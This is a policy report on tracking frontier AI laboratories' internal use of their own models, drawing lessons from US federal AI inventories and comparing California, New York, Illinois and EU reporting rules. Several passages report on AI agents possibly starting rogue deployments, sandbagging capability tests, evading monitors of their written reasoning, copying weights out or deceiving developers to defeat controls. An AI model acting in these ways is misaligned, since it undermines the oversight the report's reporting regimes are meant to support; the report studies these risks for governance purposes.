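# Tracking the Internal Use of Frontier AI: Lessons from US Federal AI Inventories

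## Federal AI inventories and the internal use of frontier models

A federal AI inventory is a yearly list of the ways a US government agency uses artificial intelligence. A presidential order of December 2020 and later rules require most civilian agencies to compile one and, with exceptions, publish it. Each entry describes an AI use case, which is a specific scenario in which the agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Examples include software that summarises patients' records for the Department of Veterans Affairs and a bot that handles calls to the department.

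AI laboratories, the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), also use AI in their own work. They use models, sometimes before the public knows those models exist, to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. Nobody outside a laboratory has a full list of these uses. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have started to ask laboratories to report the risks. For those reports to be reliable, someone has to decide what to record, who records it and who checks it. US agencies have struggled with the same questions since 2020.

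### What internal deployment is, and why outsiders miss it

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only inside the organisation that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when the system does not yet do any work, and from external deployment, when customers or the public can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses almost the same definition. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) uses a broader definition, which also includes a laboratory's own version of a public model if that version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

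The private phase can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues, and Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. More recently, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders know these facts because the companies disclosed them, and they learned of the private phase for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview only after it had ended.

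What the models do in that phase matters more than how long it lasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI aims to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading private code, launching training runs and calling on other AI systems. Staff may also work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request because the laboratory has not trained it to refuse harmful ones. It is harder to establish how common such arrangements are. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public evidence existed on which permissions laboratories give their internal systems, so part of this account is inferred from what would be useful to a laboratory.

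By contrast, a regulator could learn a fair amount about a public product without receiving any documents from the laboratory. The release itself makes the product known, and users complain about it, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and rival companies test it against their own. Kwon and Casper argue that none of these signals exists for an internal system, and that information comes out only when the company chooses to release it.

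Legal powers do not easily fill the gap. Kwon and Casper cite a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

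In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The finding is a reason to want a record of internal use, but it depended on access that the four companies agreed to give.

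### How the inventories became law

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. The order sets out nine principles for civilian uses of AI, including that they be traceable, regularly monitored and transparent (Federal Register, 2020). Section 5 created the inventory and gave the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of senior IT officials, 60 days to set its criteria and format. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI, and had to do so again every year. After finishing the list, they had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it.

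Agencies also had to check their existing AI against the order and, within 120 days of completing the inventory, produce a plan to bring each application into compliance or retire it. This requirement is worth copying, because a register of a laboratory's internal uses would do more good if listing a use could oblige somebody to fix or stop it. The order's exclusions were broad from the start, covering the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, and research and development.

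Congress put the duty into statute two years later. Section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, directs the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management and spending, to make every agency except the Defense Department prepare, maintain, share and publish an inventory. It also encourages OMB to set up a central public directory. The duty runs for five years, starting no later than 60 days after enactment, so on that wording it lapses by February 2028 unless Congress renews it. The 2020 order has no end date, but a president can withdraw it at any time.

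President Biden's administration added to the inventory requirements. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* traces the change to Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 and OMB's memo M-24-10 of 28 March 2024. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and answer extra questions about them. They also had to report aggregate figures on uses too sensitive to list individually, as did the Defense Department, which was exempt from the inventory itself. OMB left the requirement for aggregate figures out of its 2025 guidance. There is a particular reason to revive it for AI laboratories, since the projects they most want to keep off a list are likely to be the ones a regulator most wants to know about, and a count would at least show how many are missing.

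When Trump returned to office, he cancelled Biden's AI order but kept the inventory requirement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes federal use of AI as a bipartisan priority. The current requirement comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memo M-25-21, 3 April 2025), which replaced M-24-10. Each agency must inventory its AI uses at least once a year, submit the inventory to OMB and post a public version. A Chief AI Officer in each agency maintains the inventory. The memo also merged two Biden-era labels into one, "high-impact", for uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

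### One reporting year, from request to published list

OMB had published its inventory instructions in earlier years, but the 2025 version, dated 27 June, circulated only inside government until reporters obtained it, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. Agencies had until 4 November to submit their inventories and until 2 December to publish them. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set revised deadlines of 22 December 2025 for submission and 28 January 2026 for publication.

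When an agency receives the request, it has to find its uses of AI and sort them. The inventory excludes some uses, such as AI in national security systems and, with qualifications, AI for basic or applied research. The agency may report ordinary uses collectively by certifying that they exist. OMB lists 20 categories of these, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, planning travel routes and unlocking a phone by face recognition. Any use in these categories that is high-impact still needs its own entry.

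"Generating code using AI" is one of the 20 uses on OMB's list. Reporting it briefly makes sense for a department that pays pensions or inspects food. But in an AI laboratory, code generation is one of the main ways current models help build their successors, and a register that used OMB's list would reduce that activity to a single line.

Every other AI use needs its own entry, whether the agency built or bought the AI and whether it is standalone or part of a larger system. Each entry is classed as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. A retired use stays in the inventory for one more year. The agency may then remove it but may not reuse its identifier. If officials are unsure whether to list a use, they should include it.

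The agency then completes a form for each entry. The form has 23 general fields, not all of which apply to every use, and nine more for high-impact uses in full deployment.

| Part of the form | What the agency enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | Identifier, name, agency, bureau, contact address |
| Status | Stage of development, topic area, type of AI, whether the use is high-impact, whether to withhold it from the public |
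| Purpose | The problem to solve, the expected benefits, the system's outputs |
| Origin | Start date, whether the system is bought or built in-house, any vendor, security authorisation, any custom code |
| Data | Data for training and evaluation, personal information, privacy assessment, demographic variables |
| High-impact uses only | Testing before deployment, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, consultation |

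A reader of a completed form would learn roughly what a system is for and where it came from, but little about how it behaves. Agencies answer eight of the nine high-impact questions from a menu, so OMB can learn that a test took place without learning the results. The form has no field for the model or version in use, the number of people who use it, or what it has permission to change. In 2024 agencies had to state whether their riskier systems could act without direct human involvement, but OMB dropped that question in 2025, as FedScoop noted. A laboratory's inventory would need that question because its research agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step research or engineering tasks with little human steering, raise concern by acting without someone approving each step.

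An agency submits its answers on an OMB website, and OMB works with it to check that they fit the required fields. An agency that uses no AI must still tell OMB by email and post a notice on its website. The same rule would suit laboratories, because without it a regulator cannot tell whether a laboratory that submits nothing has nothing to report or has not looked.

About five weeks later, the agency publishes the public version as a machine-readable spreadsheet on a standard page of its website. OMB allows agencies to remove a use from this version where disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB expressly forbids agencies to remove a use to avoid embarrassment, to hide inefficiency, or because the public never encounters the system.

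Agencies' inventory pages vary. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* presents individual and collective lists side by side. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds estimated numbers of software licences to its collective list, which gives some idea of scale. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, 13 days after the deadline, and the agency revised it later that spring. Other agencies changed their inventories around 3 April 2026, the deadline for applying minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or stopping them. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, some added detail and some removed the high-impact label.

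OMB finally combines the files into one list and posts it on GitHub. The 2025 edition has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Published estimates of the increase over 2024 range from about 70% to 105%. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most active uses, 447, followed by NASA with 425. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

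OMB compiles its list of 3,611 AI uses from what agencies have already made public, as the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, explained in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The list therefore omits uses that agencies reported to OMB but withheld from their websites. It also omits military and intelligence uses that never entered the process. The entries range in size from small pilots to tools used by thousands of people.

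### Why compare the two, and where the comparison may fail

OMB has no direct view of agencies' computer systems, so it relies on officials to recognise a use as AI, judge whether it is in scope, classify its impact and report it. At each step, an official may make a mistake or favour the answer that creates less work, since a high-impact label brings obligations. A regulator reading a laboratory's account of its own AI use is in much the same position. Kwon and Casper observe that the California and New York statutes provide for summaries of the laboratory's risk assessments but no independent technical means of checking them.

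The federal system also has a track record, much of it public, while the laboratory rules barely have one yet. FedScoop described early inventories as "rife with inconsistency, delays, and sometimes even errors", and they took a few years to become useful. The agencies had these problems even though they had no competitors to fear. If the first laboratory reports are muddled, regulators should therefore not assume that the companies are hiding something.

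The most encouraging difference between laboratories and agencies, however, is that a laboratory runs its models on computers it controls, so it can keep central logs of which staff and programs used a model, and when. Agencies mostly lack comparable logs. Many of them buy AI as a service from outside companies; Microsoft's Copilot alone accounts for 102 of the 2025 use cases, by Government Executive's count. They also do not have to keep a record of everything staff do with AI. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Will (2026) adds in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that uses for "personal convenience" fall outside the retention rules.

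A laboratory could in principle find undeclared uses by comparing its register with its logs. How well this would work is uncertain. A log can show that a model ran for nine hours overnight, but not necessarily why. Kwon and Casper also describe internal access as looser than customers' metered, logged access, with staff able to change a system's instructions and some AI systems calling on others.

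Laboratories, however, have more reason than agencies to keep their AI use secret. Agencies have secrets too, but they do not lose customers when another department learns how they use AI for routine work. For a laboratory, the way it uses its best model may be the advantage it most wants to protect. Stix and colleagues argue that in a market where the winner may take nearly everything, companies have reason to hold back both their strongest systems and information about them. OMB's rule that embarrassment does not justify withholding information would not help much, because a laboratory could claim trade secrets, often with good reason.

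Publishing less would also mean that fewer people could check the reports. The FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software appeared in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one, which reporters could spot by comparing the two public files. If a laboratory reports only to a regulator, the regulator's staff must make all such comparisons.

Laboratories' uses also change too quickly for the federal timetable. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be able to do considerably more, although no single change looked large enough to report. One assessed system can also lead to several variants that develop separately. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists between deadlines, and a laboratory with good logs could probably do so more easily than an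 agency can. But the formal cycle is slow. More than nine months passed between OMB's request on 27 June 2025 and the last update of the consolidated list on 14 April 2026. A period of internal use as long as GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI could begin and end in that time without appearing on any list.

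## What AI laboratories must report about internal use

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules that cover AI laboratories' internal use of their own models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording. Each requires a large laboratory to publish its plan for managing the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments, which Maheshwari and colleagues call internal use risk reports. None of these rules clearly requires a laboratory to list its internal uses.

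### California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The act applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The main duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

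A revenue test works for companies that sell products but can miss a laboratory that is funded by investors and keeps its models to itself. Such a laboratory could train the most capable model in the world without having to give California a summary of the risks of using it. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. California may close this gap, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "large" covers well-resourced developers.

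A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

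The framework must cover ten topics. One is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Another is how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. California can penalise a laboratory for breaking its own framework but apparently not for adopting a weak one, as long as it covers the ten topics.

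The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A laboratory could lawfully file less often if it could defend the interval as reasonable, although Kwon and Casper call the summaries quarterly. The law does not specify what an assessment must cover, how long the summary must be or whether it must name the model.

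Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition of an incident is narrow. If a research agent copied a model's weights to an outside server, the laboratory would have to report it only if someone was hurt, if catastrophic harm followed, or if the agent had deceived the developer to defeat the developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The state may therefore never learn of a near miss inside a laboratory.

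The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may see them. Legislators made the summaries confidential in late amendments that also removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures (California Legislature, 2025, floor analysis).

There appears to be no public account of how many summaries California has received, or from whom. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymous, aggregate report, but it has to cover only safety incidents, not the number of summaries received. Publishing that number would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether laboratories were filing at all. OMB's 2024 request for totals of sensitive uses is a precedent.

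*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For internal use, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no duty to review the summaries and no express power to demand the assessments behind them.

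### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps California's thresholds and ten framework topics. Laboratories will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

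The New York office has more control over the summaries than its Californian counterpart. A laboratory needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The office may also pass summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's law expressly permits this only for incident reports and reports from employees. A laboratory must report an incident to the office within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred.

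New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years or whenever the information materially changes. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike the federal inventories, which list agencies' AI use cases, its required contents do not include the company's models or how it uses them.

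The office could probably ask for more. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. New York might therefore be able to require a list of internal uses by regulation, without a new statute. It is uncertain whether a court would read those clauses so broadly.

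Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Laboratories will send their summaries to the state's emergency management agency. The text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, requires yearly registration and protects whistleblowers.

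The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires laboratories to publish a framework from 1 January 2028. It sets no separate start date for the duty to send summaries, so that duty seems to begin when the act takes effect, a year earlier. The difference may matter little in practice, since the same laboratories already publish frameworks for California. Yearly outside audits also begin in 2028, and auditors will have to consider whether the laboratory complied with the summary requirement, because it is in the section they must check.

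In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. These apply when a large developer fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident, does not follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The share is far smaller for the leading laboratories, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine how much they disclose.

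### Federal law

The National Law Review reported that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, and both New York and Illinois completed their laws afterwards. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

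The state laws already allow a milder form of federal substitution. Each lets officials designate a federal rule that a laboratory may follow instead of the state's own. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, so the summaries of internal-use risk would continue. The Illinois clause is broader and treats a laboratory that meets a designated federal standard as complying, to that extent, with the whole act. That standard must provide for incident reports and independent audits but need not require anything on internal use, so the summaries could arguably lapse in Illinois.

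In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand model weights. The bill would require any developer of advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to take part in a federal evaluation programme. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would have no force against a model that never left the company. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California's law tries to answer.

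### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce the risks from developing and using them. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must still show that they meet the act.

The Code contains the provision closest to a register of internal uses. Measure 7.1, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, requires a company to describe a model's past and expected uses to the European AI Office. The description must cover any work the model does in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. A laboratory that used a model to write training code or grade its successor's answers would have to mention it. But the description covers each model as a whole, so a single paragraph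 on "research and engineering" might satisfy the measure. A federal agency would need a separate entry for each use outside OMB's list of routine ones.

Timing is a further difficulty, because this description belongs to a Model Report, which a company must produce when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper explain how a model that stays inside the company could count as placed on the market. The act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market, but it also covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Since internal use normally means connecting a model to tools and company infrastructure, Kwon and Casper think that the act would cover most working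 internal models, except those in systems that qualify for its research exemption.

Later in the same paper, however, they write that regulators mainly receive a high-level framework for internal-only systems, because Model Reports depend on a model being placed on the market. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If Recital 97 counts internal integration as placement on the market, a Model Report should be due, along with the description of uses. If it does not, the AI Office may learn about those uses only when the model is released. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries of the act remain untested.

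Other parts of the Code are clearer about what companies must consider. It defines "use" to include use by the company itself and counts the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Companies must also guard against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. Fines can be larger than in the American states, since the act allows the European Commission to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

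### Accounts of risk and lists of uses

| Rules | Unit | Frequency | Publicity | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventory | Each AI use case | Yearly | Public, with exceptions | OMB checks that answers fit the form; outsiders can compare yearly lists | No fine; agencies must stop high-impact uses that lack minimum safeguards |
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the laboratory chooses | Framework public, summaries confidential | No independent check of summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
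| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | As in California | No independent check of summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Each model, with a description of its uses | On placement on the market, then after material changes | Report goes to the AI Office | AI Office can request further documents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

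There is a reasonable case for asking laboratories about risk instead of uses. The federal list has 3,611 entries, and readers have to work hard to find the ones that matter. A complete list from a laboratory where models write most of the code might be even longer and more tedious. Maheshwari and colleagues would let a laboratory report only on its riskiest internal model, provided it explains why its argument about that model also covers similar ones.

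The reader of a risk summary cannot tell what the laboratory left out. Suppose a summary concludes that agents with access to training code are acceptably safe because staff monitor them closely. Another team may have given the same model access, without that monitoring, to the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe. The summary could be accurate, and the regulator would still have no reason to ask about the second use. A federal inventory has gaps too, but an outsider can at least look for a known system and notice that it is missing.

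A laboratory could reduce this problem by keeping a full register itself and stating in each summary which entries the assessment did and did not cover. It would not have to send the state the full register every three months. The state laws allow this approach but do not require it.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, before New York had finalised its law or Illinois had passed one, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment. They argued that the scope of the rules was unclear, that assessments at fixed points could not keep up with systems that change continuously, and that regulators lacked the information to know what was happening inside a company.

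The later laws do little to clarify scope. All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a laboratory never has to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Kwon and Casper overstate the problem, though, when they treat the undefined word "extensively" as the threshold for regulated internal use. In the statutes, the word qualifies only the framework's description of how a laboratory reviews its safeguards. The duties to manage internal-use risk and to send summaries apply to "internal use" without that qualification.

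Kwon and Casper suggest instead basing obligations on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the laboratory to answer those questions honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could catch a harmless system that runs all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

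The paper's criticism of assessments at fixed points still holds. The state laws require reports more often than the yearly federal inventory, and New York can now refuse a schedule that it considers too slow. But the laboratory still decides when a model has changed enough to require new public disclosures, and none of the states defines which changes to an internal system should prompt a new assessment. The EU Code names some triggers, such as access to additional tools or more computing power when the model runs, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

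The state summaries also have no permanent identifiers like those in the federal inventory. No state law requires a laboratory to name its internal systems consistently from one summary to the next. An official comparing April's summary with July's might be unable to tell whether a system had been retired, renamed or left out.

Since January, the law has made the most progress on regulators' lack of information. Illinois has joined New York in requiring developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask. Both states will publish the names of registered developers. California still has no register of companies, and no state will have a register of internal systems.

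Employees are another possible source. California and Illinois protect staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law, while New York's act has no such protection. These protections cover people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with research agents every day may be the first to see one misbehave, but would not necessarily qualify. The general whistleblower laws of California and Illinois still apply.

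### What laboratories disclose voluntarily

Some laboratories already publish more about internal use than the state laws require. Maheshwari and colleagues draw many of their examples from Anthropic, which issued a general risk report in February 2026 and separate reports on particular models. The system card that accompanied the announcement of its Mythos Preview model describes a 24-hour review before internal deployment. The review included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities.

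Some of these disclosures are unflattering. Anthropic reported that its training of Mythos Preview had accidentally taken account of the model's written reasoning, which staff rely on to monitor the model's behavior. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and Anthropic was unsure how far the error had affected the final model. A regulator would want to know this before relying on a summary that listed monitoring of written reasoning as a safeguard.

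Voluntary reports are limited because the company chooses what to publish and when. Other laboratories' documents are often plans rather than records of what happened. In their safety frameworks, Google DeepMind describes possible safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments, and OpenAI calls for protection against malicious insiders as well as outsiders. Neither statement shows where the company is using its models.

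Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common template for these reports, which would make them easier to compare. Laboratories would assess whether a model, or an employee misusing one, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. Evidence on means includes tests of hacking ability and measures of how much research the model already does. To test for motive, laboratories can place a model in staged situations where it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Evidence on opportunity includes the model's "internal use cases and permissions". A register would supply that information, without which a laboratory would struggle to show that it had considered every opportunity.

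The template also calls for laboratories to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they omit. With these explanations, a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. METR gave such an explanation in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act as an agent.

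The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, tried to compare OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by surveying them on internal deployment. It asked, among other things, whether outside safety tests took place before a model went into broad internal use. One company said they did, another said they took place afterwards, and a third said only some took place before.

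Answers about safety requirements varied just as much. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployments, while another applied the same effort to internal and external ones. OpenAI cited its framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach or are forecast to reach "Critical" capability, whether or not the company releases them. OpenAI had no such model at the time.

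The survey also asked which safeguards companies require for broad internal deployment. Only one company selected logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. The others may keep partial logs or delete them sooner, and one replied that its approach depended on the product and the type of harm. Some laboratories may therefore have to start keeping records for long enough before they can readily check a register against them.

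## What counts as one entry

A laboratory has to decide what one line of its register stands for before it can check the register against its logs. The line could be a model, a tool, a task or one team's use of a tool. Federal agencies made this choice in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022, and 56 agencies published 3,611 for 2025. The 2022 figure includes uses that agencies withheld from the public, while the 2025 figure excludes them. OMB also changed the rules on what to count between those years.

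### Defining AI and a use of it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists six of the government's definitions of AI. The Environmental Protection Agency's definition covers data processing that performs functions associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning and self-improvement. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A program that forecasts how many calls a help line will receive next week could arguably meet the second definition but not the first. GAO has also described tax-preparation software as part of a first wave of AI.

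The inventories use another definition, from the defence authorisation act for 2019, which has several alternative tests. For example, a system can qualify because it learns from data or because it is designed to think or act like a human. OMB kept this definition in its 2025 guidance.

Laboratories are unlikely to dispute that a frontier model is AI, so their borderline cases are the smaller models around it. Stix and colleagues leave small, specialised systems out of their proposals because most pose little risk, but they name control monitors, which watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, as a possible exception. A laboratory may justify giving a research agent wide permissions because a monitor is watching it. If the laboratory's register covers only frontier models, it will omit the monitor, and readers will not know if the laboratory later replaces that monitor with a cheaper one.

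The term "use case" is no more precise. At the time of GAO's audit, the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies adopt AI, defined it as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. OMB's 2025 definition refers instead to a specific scenario. An agency could list a problem it hoped to solve one day under the older definition, but the newer one requires an activity. Neither definition makes clear whether two offices using the same tool for the same job have one use case or two.

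Under its own rule for 2024, the Department of Justice combined entries from different parts of the department if they used the same commercial tool for the same single purpose. It also combined entries for litigation software, even though the AI features, purposes and settings varied. The department acknowledged that this variation might affect whether a particular use had consequences for people's rights, and it began work on a common policy for these tools. Meanwhile, a reader of the combined entry could not tell the riskier uses from the others. A laboratory that listed "coding agent" once for the whole company would create the same problem, because the risk depends on what each team lets the agent do.

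### GAO's audit of the inventories

GAO's audit ran from April 2022 to December 2023 and covered 23 of the 24 largest agencies. It left out the Defense Department, on which GAO had recently published separate reports. GAO compared each entry in the lists that agencies had sent to OMB, and in the public versions, with the guidance and template that the Chief Information Officers Council had issued in 2021. At a minimum, an entry needed a name, a contact, a summary, a life-cycle stage and a statement of whether the agency could release it to the public. GAO also ran electronic tests for obvious errors and asked officials about what it found.

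The auditors compared the lists with the instructions and did not search the agencies' computer systems, so this method can find entries that are incomplete or break the rules, but not uses that an agency left off its list.

Of the 23 agencies, 20 reported a total of 1,241 uses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which was exempt) said they had none. Only five of the 20 lists had complete information for every entry. They came from the Justice and Education Departments, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Personnel Management. The other 15 had gaps or errors.

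| Problem | Agencies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Missing one or more required fields | 13 | 346 lacked a life-cycle stage |
| Life-cycle stage not among the form's options | 9 | 151 |
| Research uses that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 with matching names and summaries |
| Uses that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department alone |

Agencies reported that they were currently using AI in only about 200 of the 1,241 entries, and almost half of the entries were plans. Treating the total as the number of AI systems in use in the government would overstate the confirmed figure about sixfold. The true figure was probably higher than 200, though, because some of the 346 entries with no stage listed may have described working systems.

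The division between public and withheld uses is also unreliable. GAO counted 888 entries as public and 353 as sensitive or undisclosed, but it put an entry in the second group whenever the agency had left the question blank. The 353 therefore include both uses that agencies chose to withhold and uses for which they gave no answer. A laboratory's form should require an explicit answer and a reason for withholding a use. Otherwise, a regulator will be unable to tell whether the laboratory was protecting a trade secret or had skipped the question.

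An inventory can be incomplete even if every entry in it is filled out fully. The Department of Justice was one of the five agencies whose entries had no gaps. Its 2024 inventory had 241 entries, which it described as a 1,507% increase on the year before, implying that the 2023 list had about 15. The department had gathered information from all 42 of its components under new and more demanding rules. Its use of AI may also have grown that year, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the increase came from greater use and how much from more reporting.

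Agencies gave GAO several explanations for the errors. Some blamed staff mistakes, as the US Agency for International Development did for the research projects on its list. Others had read the instructions differently. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to move into use. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a life-cycle stage because, its officials said, none of the choices described its systems accurately and the form had no "other" option.

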